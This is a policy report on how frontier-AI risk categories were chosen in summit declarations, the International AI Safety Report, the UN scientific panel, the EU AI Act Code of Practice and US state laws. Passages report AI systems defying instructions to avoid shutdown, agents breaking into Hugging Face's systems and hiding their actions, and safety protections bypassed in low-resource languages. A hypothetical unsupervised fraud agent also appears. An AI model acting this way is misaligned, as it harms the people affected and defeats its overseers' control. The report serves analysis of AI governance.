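| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "biotechnology" | "cybersecurity" | "unintended issues of control" | "disinformation", as a risk that AI may amplify |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | "chemical or biological weapons" | not named | "evade human oversight" | only as a means of evading oversight |
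| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | not named | not named | not named | not named |
| Paris statement, 2025 | not named | not named | not named | "information integrity" |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | not named | not named | not named | not named |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | "Biological and chemical risks" | "Cyberattacks" | "Loss of control" | "Influence and manipulation" |

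A summit declaration contains only what dozens of states will sign together, which may be much less than any one of them believes, so the later declarations do not show that governments had stopped caring about these risks. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, called safety and security "critical priorities" in a foreword to the 2026 report and drew attention to tests for dangerous capabilities. His government left all of this out of the declaration it negotiated that month.

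### The International AI Safety Report narrows its scope

Each version of the report has come out before a summit. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, where ministers took note of it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, ahead of Paris, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. The second appeared in February 2026, just before New Delhi. The report's secretariat is partly based in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so Britain has kept supporting the work as the summits' agenda has changed.

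More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the second edition. Bengio and colleagues list every country represented at Bletchley except the United States, plus Mexico and New Zealand, although many of the report's writers work at American universities. The experts gave only technical feedback. Their involvement shows that the report was widely reviewed, but it does not commit their governments to its choice of risks.

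The 2026 edition has eight sections on risks. Four match the short list, except that radiological and nuclear weapons are missing. The other four cover AI-generated content and criminal activity, reliability, the labour market, and human autonomy. Going by the contents page, the four matching sections fill about 29 of 51 pages, and the section on loss of control is the longest of the eight.

The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2026 edition no longer addresses. Bengio explains in his foreword that the team narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation" to focus on "emerging risks", which the report defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. His reasons are that high uncertainty about these risks makes careful analysis especially valuable, and that a narrower report can complement other work, including that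 of the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

The report also cites the Bletchley Declaration for support, accurately quoting its reference to the "particular safety risks" of frontier AI. It acknowledges that the declaration also recognised broader concerns such as fairness and privacy. But the declaration is not enough to determine how much space each subject deserves, since the 2025 edition was written under the same mandate and included the topics that its successor dropped.

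The idea of emerging risks does not fully explain the new contents either. Scams and fake intimate images are already common, and criminals do not need the most advanced models to make them, yet the report has a section on them. Effects on jobs and human autonomy are social consequences of widespread use, much as environmental damage is. The report does not explain why it kept these two subjects but left out the environment. Perhaps the writers expected them to change more as models grow more capable, and AI agents that can do a day's work unaided matter for employment. But the same argument could apply to privacy, since a more capable model can infer more about people from scattered data.

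The narrowing therefore brought the report closer to the short list, though the two were not identical. The report also provides evidence that policymakers can use to judge why a risk on the list, such as cyber offence, belongs in a law, whereas the summit declarations offer only a sentence or two.

### What the UN panel has covered

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members from all regions, and its co-chairs are Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, though the panel and the report cover different parts of the subject.

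In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) sorted its findings into seven domains, ranging from the economy and the environment to human rights, culture and child safety. Security is part of one domain, and none is devoted to CBRN weapons, cyber offence or loss of control. The panel did not try to cover every possible risk.

Parts of the short list still appear throughout the executive summary. The panel warned that AI could help inexperienced people misuse biotechnology or carry out cyberattacks, and that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also described how persuasive content, some of it deliberately misleading, can gradually weaken the "shared reality" that democratic debate depends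 on.

The panel also described dangers that receive little attention in the summit texts. It reported that chatbots that reinforce their users' existing beliefs have been linked to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. It was also concerned that AI is concentrated in a few companies and countries. It cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The panel thought concentration on this scale could undermine democratic accountability.

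It is unclear whether the panel will cover everything that the *International AI Safety Report* dropped. One of its domains has the environment in its title, and bias and privacy would fit under human rights, but copyright has no obvious place. The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, and its next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

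Meanwhile the panel has begun to publish shorter briefs, the first of them on loss of control, one of the risks on the short list. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), released on 21 September, examines the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It names three conditions that together could cause people to lose control of an AI system: its goal is not the one they intended, it is able to pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. According to Bengio, all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

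The panel's more immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It also drew a more serious one, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better security around the agents would help, but it might not hold once they can understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating uncertainty about whether one will happen as a sign of safety.

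The UN panel also defines loss of control differently from the *International AI Safety Report*, although Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. The panel's definition is that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, which is close to the EU's wording and looser than the February report's test. Scientific bodies that governments rely on may therefore disagree about whether a given incident counts as loss of control.

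The panel's second brief, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarised in November 2026, returned to the concerns of Paris and New Delhi. It found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, for example by using specialised systems in health and agriculture. It also found that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. This matters for the short list too, because a model that refuses a request for help with a weapon in English might grant it in another language.

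## How did the European Union settle on four risks?

While the summits moved on to other subjects, the European Union turned much of the 2023 agenda into legal duties. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The binding articles define the term but do not list the risks. Independent experts, whom the European Commission had chosen to draft a code of practice, had to list them. They proposed six in November 2024 and ended with four in July 2025.

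### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(65) sets three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from a model's developer to the companies that build products on it and their customers.

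Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. This standard rises as the technology improves. A hacking skill that only the best model had in 2024 may be common two years later. On a strict reading, the danger would then no longer be specific to the most advanced models, even though more people could cause it.

The first condition caused most of the later argument. The definition mentions fundamental rights only as one of the areas where harm can make a risk significant. It is less clear whether a risk to those rights must also arise from abilities that only the most advanced models have.

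Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, gives examples. Some are the EU legislators' own, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. The others come from "international approaches" and include misuse, problems of control, CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, self-replication, bias and discrimination, disinformation, and harm to privacy. Much of the wording matches the G7 code of October 2023, and the phrase about control matches the Bletchley Declaration. A recital helps courts and regulators interpret a law but imposes no duties.

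Article 56(1) requires codes of practice to take international approaches into account, so the drafters had a legal reason to consult existing lists. But those lists did not determine which risks to include, because the G7 code supports including bias and privacy as clearly as CBRN weapons and cyber offence.

### From six risks to four

The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Companies that signed would have to treat all six as systemic and could add others, such as major accidents or large-scale surveillance. The drafters had not yet settled the criteria for a systemic risk, and asked for comments on them.

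Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, was an early critic. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) objected that automated AI research was "not in itself a risk or even a hazard", but at best a factor that could make other risks worse. The drafters, who received 354 responses to the first draft, soon reached a similar view. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they clarified that capabilities are not risks in themselves and made automated research an example under "loss of human oversight", their new name for loss of control.

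Making automated research part of loss of control was tidier, but it narrowed the subject. A company could use its models to speed up its own research, keep them under full control, and gain a lead that no rival or government could match. The first draft referred to a much faster pace of AI development, which might have covered this case. After the change, a company had less reason to consider what might happen if the automation worked as intended.

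The second draft therefore had five "selected" risks. It also had a lower tier of risks that companies had to consider, including privacy infringements, illegal content and system-wide reliance on a small number of models.

The drafters also explained how they had made their selection. Apart from the legal definition and the nature of each risk, they used three practical tests:

- Major international frameworks sufficiently recognise the risk. Their examples included the G7 code and the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*.
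- A model provider can meaningfully assess it, or could reasonably develop a way to do so.
- AI companies, scientists or others have already shown that they can assess some aspects of it.

These tests favour risks that are already on other lists and that companies already know how to measure. That is sensible for a code that companies must be able to follow, but it makes the EU's agreement with earlier lists weaker evidence that these are the gravest dangers. Some of the same people also worked on both the earlier lists and the code. Yoshua Bengio chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation. *Frontier AI Regulation* had given four very similar examples in 2023, and its first-named author, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of the working group on governance.

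In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to a separate list for "potential consideration". The compulsory list has four selected risks. The second list also includes privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, the environment and financial stability. A company would have to assess a risk on the second list only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

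The drafters explained that they wanted to focus the list on risks that met this condition, and that they thought other rules would deal better with some of the rest. The rules they named were the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology companies.

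Discrimination was still one of the five selected risks in the second draft. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a policy brief from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, nevertheless reports criticism that this draft had already made discrimination optional.

Manipulation stayed on the list throughout, but its definition changed with each draft. The November 2024 draft included misinformation, loss of trust in the media, and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", all of which could happen without anyone trying to manipulate people. The second draft concentrated on election interference and coordinated campaigns. The third covered cases where a person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, with significant harm on a large scale, and gave large-scale fraud as an example. The final definition drops the fraud example,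 no longer requires a changed decision, and covers beliefs as well as behaviour.

The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025 with the same four categories, now called "specified systemic risks". Automated AI research still appears in the definition of loss of control, which refers to "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems", and in a separate list of capabilities that may be sources of risk. Discrimination is now an example of a risk that companies must consider, and "discriminatory bias" is one of the propensities they should examine. The definition of manipulation also mentions exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion.

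| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory, with misinformation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
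| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | An example to consider |

### How the final text works

Measure 2.1 of the Code automatically includes the four specified risks in a company's assessment, and the company does not have to show that they meet the legal definition. Any other risk is included only if the company identifies it through its own search.

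That search starts from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include major accidents, privacy, public mental health, non-human welfare and concentration of power. The company must consider what it knows about its model and similar ones, including past incidents, and any relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

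It then analyses each candidate. Appendix 1.2 separates three "essential" characteristics from six "contributing" ones. The essential characteristics are the three conditions in the legal definition. The contributing characteristics are:

- The risk grows with a model's capabilities or may emerge at the frontier.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
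- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- The damage is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code has no scoring system for the contributing characteristics. They can strengthen the case for including a risk, but a risk that lacks an essential characteristic falls outside the legal definition, however many contributing ones it has.

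The duty to search is stronger than in the third draft, which gave companies a list of risks for "potential consideration". Companies must now carry out the search and draw on the examples. They can skip the analysis only for the four specified risks, which are also the only ones that always require capability tiers. Torchio and Goodger welcome the stronger duty but go too far in writing that the final version no longer distinguishes between systemic risks.

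### Concentration of power as a test case

The drafters added "concentration of power" to the examples only in the final text. Because the Code names this risk, a developer about to release a model that can do most of the work of programmers, analysts and administrators would struggle to justify leaving it off the initial list of candidate risks. How the developer then treats the risk depends on the kind of power it has in mind.

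The danger might be economic, with thousands of European businesses coming to depend on a few developers, which could then raise prices, favour their own products or cut off a customer. The impact on the EU market would be significant, and the dependence would spread along the value chain as more companies built on the same models. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a developer's market power may come more from its data centres, capital and existing customers than from anything its newest model can do. The company could reasonably conclude that the risk fails this condition.

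A small group inside a government or company might use the model to seize political power by replacing the officials, engineers or soldiers who could otherwise stop it by refusing to cooperate. This danger depends on frontier capabilities, because a weaker model could not do these people's work, and it would severely affect fundamental rights and society. But if only the group uses the model, the harm may not spread across the value chain, and a developer could argue that the risk does not qualify for that reason. A regulator might answer that selling the same model to many governments and companies would spread the danger widely enough.

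Although the doubt about the value chain remains, the contributing characteristics support including the political case. A seizure of power could happen quickly, would need few people and would be hard to reverse. Under the Code's recitals, companies should also take a precautionary approach where the science is incomplete, and extrapolate from current trends in AI development.

If the developer decided that the risk was systemic, it would have to test for it, and this risk has far fewer established tests than hacking or knowledge of pathogens. The developer also has an unusual conflict of interest, because it decides whether its own product would give too much power to itself or its customers.

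### The argument over fundamental rights

Digital-rights groups protested strongly against the third draft. One of the most detailed protests, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), disputes both of the drafters' reasons for making fundamental rights optional.

CDT first objects that the drafters read the Act too narrowly. A model has to be highly capable before the rules on systemic risk apply to it. Under the draft, a company would then also have to link each further risk to those capabilities. CDT thinks this second step could exclude serious harms that arise because so many people and products rely on the same model. It points out that recital 110 names discrimination and privacy, and that under the Act, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

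A joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, made a similar case. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's rights group 5Rights and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. According to CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), some of the Act's negotiators, including representatives of the European Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council, had also rejected the drafters' interpretation in a letter published on 25 March. The groups added that under Article 51 a model can qualify for the stricter rules if its impact is equivalent to that of high-impact capabilities.

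The drafters have the better argument on the wording. The definition first requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and it mentions reach and fundamental rights only to explain what makes the impact significant. Article 51 determines which models the rules cover, not which risks their providers must assess. The negotiators' letter is useful evidence of what they intended, but it cannot change the text they adopted.

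However, the drafters did not apply the condition evenly. They kept manipulation on the compulsory list, even though much less advanced models can also produce persuasive falsehoods. If manipulation qualifies because better models make it worse, some forms of discrimination might qualify too. CDT cites research on African American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it. This shows that bias can grow with scale, but not that it requires a frontier model. The final Code makes the same distinction and treats growth with capabilities as only a contributing characteristic.

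On the second reason, that other laws would cover the omitted risks, CDT's case is stronger. Consider a small company that builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model. If the model is biased against some applicants, the tool may be too, and so may hundreds of other tools built on it. CDT went through the laws that the drafters had named and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's main protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, such as the recruitment tool, and not to the model underneath. Even for a high-risk system, the duty to manage risks covers only those that its provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.
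- Under the GDPR, regulators decide case by case whether a model falls within the law, and companies have considerable freedom in choosing safeguards.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies only to designated "gatekeepers" and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

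The drafters' side reasonably replied that harms to rights often become clear only when someone puts a model to a particular use, a point the joint letter also addresses. For example, a recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model might reject a job applicant, and the tool's provider knows far more about the job and the applicants than the model's developer does. But the provider may be unable to find or correct a bias that came from the model's training. The third draft required developers to share only limited information about training data with the companies that build on their models.

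Being covered by other laws also cannot be enough reason to leave a risk off the list. Countries already prohibit computer crime and biological weapons, but the drafters still made companies assess both, presumably because they thought prevention at the level of the model would add something. CDT and its allies were making the same argument about discrimination.

The signatories of the joint letter also objected to the drafters' reliance on industry practice. They quoted an aim of making compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting a type of safety framework that "many companies are already using". Of the company frameworks the drafters cited, the signatories found only one that set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully. Hugging Face had made a similar complaint earlier, suggesting that the taxonomy followed the topics large developers were already willing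 to discuss. Companies may have had good reasons for choosing those topics, but their priorities are a poor guide to what the law should require beyond what they already do.

### Hugging Face's case for a shorter list

While CDT wanted more compulsory risks, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted only cyber offence as concrete enough to measure and mitigate. It proposed moving CBRN, manipulation and loss of control to the optional list, at least until the Code's first review two years later. It argued that without an accepted scientific method for testing these risks, large companies could produce loosely related tests, while small and open developers that relied on shared research could not show that they had done enough.

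Later events have weakened some of these objections. Hugging Face described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, in an incident that fits the EU's definition of loss of control fairly well. On biological risks, Hugging Face cited a study that found no immediate danger from the models of the time, but later in 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices. Its doubts about manipulation have held up better, since researchers have found little evidence that AI is widely used to manipulate people outside experiments.

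In its earlier comments, Hugging Face also thought that the greatest systemic harm would probably come from companies carelessly using immature AI on a very large scale, but no draft made this a compulsory category. It compared the risk to the global computer outage caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, and imagined a similar failure in AI-generated code. The final Code mentions major accidents and critical infrastructure among its examples, but a company must assess such an accident only if it falls under one of the four named risks or the company decides that the risk meets the three essential characteristics.

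### What the compromise settled

The critics won part of what they asked for. Companies must now search for risks to fundamental rights, and the examples include discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. But the condition about high-impact capabilities stayed, and each company applies it to its own model.

Outside evaluators provide only a partial check. CDT had complained that under the third draft, evaluators would examine the risks a company had identified, with no duty to look for ones it had missed. The final Code still organises their evaluations around identified risks, but it also requires some open-ended testing and gives independent researchers access to models after release, which may reveal problems the company did not expect.

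The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the safety chapter continued to defend the narrow reading in a statement published with the final Code. They called the link to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition. They had assumed that the rules would apply to only about five to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold and to state that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Such a statement would make it easier for companies to set aside most of the examples in Appendix 1.1.

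### Enforcement since August 2026

Since the Commission gained its enforcement powers, its most visible interventions have concerned risks on the list. When its spokesman raised the possibility of a recall in September, he also urged providers to get their advanced models "under control", Cornelißen reported. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

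The AI Office does not appear to have issued guidance on which risks, other than the four, it considers systemic. In a note to the second draft, it had suggested that parts of the taxonomy might belong in official guidelines, because the legal definition has to mean the same for companies that sign the Code and those that do not. Without such guidelines, two companies with similar models could reach opposite conclusions about discrimination or concentration of power and both claim to have followed the Code.

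In July 2026, discussions with the signatories covered how information about the real-world use of models could help assess systemic risks, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information could matter most for risks outside the four. A laboratory test may show whether a model can write malicious code, but biased decisions or damage to users' mental health may become apparent only after many people have used a model for months.

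Staffing may limit how closely the AI Office can check what companies leave out. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the office's AI safety unit. A small team will probably prioritise the four risks that every company must assess, especially after a summer of serious incidents.

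Complaints could draw attention to other harms. The Commission has opened separate complaint channels for the public, companies that build on general-purpose models, and whistleblowers, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The provider of the recruitment tool could now report a model developer that it believes has neglected its duties. The same article describes an amendment to the AI Act that covers another of the risks the drafters had made optional. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. Legislators thus gave these harms a firm rule, but applied it to systems, as the drafters had preferred.

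The next review of the Code is due by 2027, and Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to add discrimination to the list of systemic risks. CDT gained a more formal role on 16 November 2026, when the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, deputy director of CDT's European branch, as one of its two co-chairs. At the same meeting, Uuk reports, the AI Office presented a review of recent developments in AI, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, which the drafters had removed as a separate risk almost two years earlier.

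## How did US states write the list into law, and what did they leave out?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models, and the three laws define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words. The definition covers CBRN weapons, loss of control, and certain crimes, including cyberattacks, that a model commits without human supervision. It leaves out manipulation and many attacks that the EU would treat as cyber offence. California's legislators settled the wording on their second attempt, and the other two states then copied it.

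### The bill that California's governor vetoed

The first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists four kinds of "critical harm" that a model might cause or "materially enable":

- Mass casualties from the creation or use of a CBRN weapon
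- Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- The same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- "Other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity

An earlier version of the bill had a more explicit test of uplift. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The final bill applied the same idea by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

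Loss of control was not itself a critical harm. A model that escaped its developer's control would cause a critical harm only if it went on to cause one of the harms on the list. Developers did have to be able to shut their models down completely, and the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) could count as a safety incident.

SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes much of his veto message,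 and the quoted objections concern which models and uses to regulate. He did not dispute that the listed harms were worth preventing, and wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

### SB 53, element by element

Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to propose a better approach. In June 2025 they recommended that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed some of their advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

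SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. It requires large developers to explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, but it does not set a maximum level of risk. The definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, therefore determines what developers must write about. To meet the definition, a risk must have all of the following elements.

There must be a **foreseeable and material risk** that the developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or release of the model, will "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the only cause, and nobody has to have been hurt yet.

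The possible harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy, damage or take property worth over $1 billion. Property may be intangible, but a separate provision excludes any loss in the value of equity, such as a fall in share prices.

The deaths, injuries or losses must all arise from one incident. The definitions do not explain where one incident ends and the next begins.

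**One of three kinds of conduct.** The incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- Providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- Carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- Evading the control of its developer or user

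The last item made SB 53 the first of these state laws to treat loss of control as a danger in itself. The item is worded more broadly than the example in Executive Order 14110, because it would also cover a model that openly ignored an order to stop.

Three exclusions also apply. The first is for information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data). A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. SB 1047 would have been more lenient, letting developers point to models too small for the bill to cover. The second is for lawful activity of the federal government. The third is for harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

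The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It therefore does not address Newsom's point about smaller models. The legislature acknowledged in its findings, which AGORA reproduces, that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed".

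### What the last amendments removed

In July, two months before SB 53 passed, its definition set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lowering the threshold to 50 broadened the definition, but most of the other changes narrowed it.

The July version covered harm arising from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final text covers only harm from a single incident. The July version also included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whereas the final text includes only cyberattacks conducted without meaningful human oversight. Legislators also replaced a general reference to serious or violent felonies with two named crimes, murder and assault.

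According to the committee's September analysis, legislators had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns, partly by "narrowing and refining various definitions". Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

Oddly, the change to cyberattacks means that the same harm may or may not be covered, depending on whether humans supervise the attack. Suppose a criminal gang uses AI agents to lock the records of hundreds of hospitals, and more than 50 patients die. If the gang chooses the hospitals, reviews the weaknesses the agents find and orders the attack, humans have supervised it and it probably falls outside the definition. If the gang starts the agents and lets them run unsupervised, the attack probably falls inside. The EU's definition of cyber offence would cover both attacks.

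The amended bill covers models that assist with CBRN weapons, but no longer covers those that assist with cyberattacks. The committee's reasoning does not justify this distinction. The committee wrote that each kind of conduct on the list would once have required expert knowledge, and gave the example that a frontier model can write the code for a virus. But a model that writes a virus for a human hacker is assisting in an attack, so the amended bill would not cover it.

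### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had started from a different text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. It passed in June 2025, three months before SB 53. It covered "critical harm" to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, caused by either a CBRN weapon or a model that committed a crime with no meaningful human intervention. The act did not list cyberattacks separately, and it included evading human control only among the things developers had to test for. Like SB 1047, it would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

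Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, only after legislators agreed to replace most of it. In a memorandum, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her first proposal copied SB 53 nearly verbatim, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

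The New York State Senate's text of the amendments repeats California's definition, including the single incident, the three kinds of conduct and the exclusion for equity. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, calls the two definitions identical. The laws differ in procedure. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. New York also allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and lets its Department of Financial Services make further rules. The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

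Illinois became the third state to act when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Act's definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to those in the other two states' laws. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a safety framework begins a year later.

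Illinois went further than California by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California's legislators had removed this requirement from SB 53. The auditors will check whether a company has met its duties under the Illinois Act, which concern catastrophic risks. A company could therefore pass an audit without ever considering how its model might affect an election.

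In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. The laws do differ in their reporting deadlines, fines and audits, but they cover the same risks. This is weak evidence that three legislatures separately reached the same view of the dangers, because New York replaced its own list with California's. Massachusetts and Michigan have also considered frontier AI bills, but neither had enacted one when Illinois passed its law.

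| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Must be a single incident? | Covers cyberattacks that people direct? | Covers loss of control separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed, 2024 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | No | Yes, on critical infrastructure | No |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 (replaced) | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | No | No | Only as something to test for |
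| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | No, a scheme or course of conduct also counts | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | No | Yes |

### Three invented events

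Applying the shared definition to particular events makes it easier to see what it covers. Strictly, the definition concerns the risk of such an event, so a developer should ask these questions before anything happens.

A man with no laboratory training spends several months asking a frontier model how to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen. The model corrects his mistakes at each stage. He releases the pathogen in a railway station, and 80 people die.

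More than 50 people have died, and one release is clearly a single incident. A human planned everything, but the weapons provision requires only assistance from the model. The case therefore depends on what help he got. An explanation of why his cultures kept failing and how to fix them would probably count as expert-level assistance. The exclusion for public information applies if the model's answers contained only what he could have read in a textbook.

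The difficult cases lie between these two, where every fact is public but the model has selected and combined them for one person's situation. The committee had such cases in mind when it contrasted a search engine, which might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a model that can "synthesize that information" and guide the user through making one. On this reading, combined advice would not be "substantially similar" to the scattered sources, though no court has yet had to decide this.

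A company tells an AI agent to raise money and then stops monitoring it. The agent runs a fraud campaign, posing as banks and relatives in phone calls and messages. It persuades 40,000 people to send it an average of $30,000 each, a total loss of $1.2 billion.

This event passes most of the test, because taking money by lying is theft by false pretence, nobody supervised the agent, and the loss exceeds $1 billion. But it may not meet the requirement that the loss come from a single incident. If each deception counts as a separate incident, even the largest loss is a tiny fraction of the threshold. A prosecutor could argue that one agent following one plan caused one incident with 40,000 victims. However, legislators removed the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have covered this situation, so a court might well conclude that they meant to exclude such cases.

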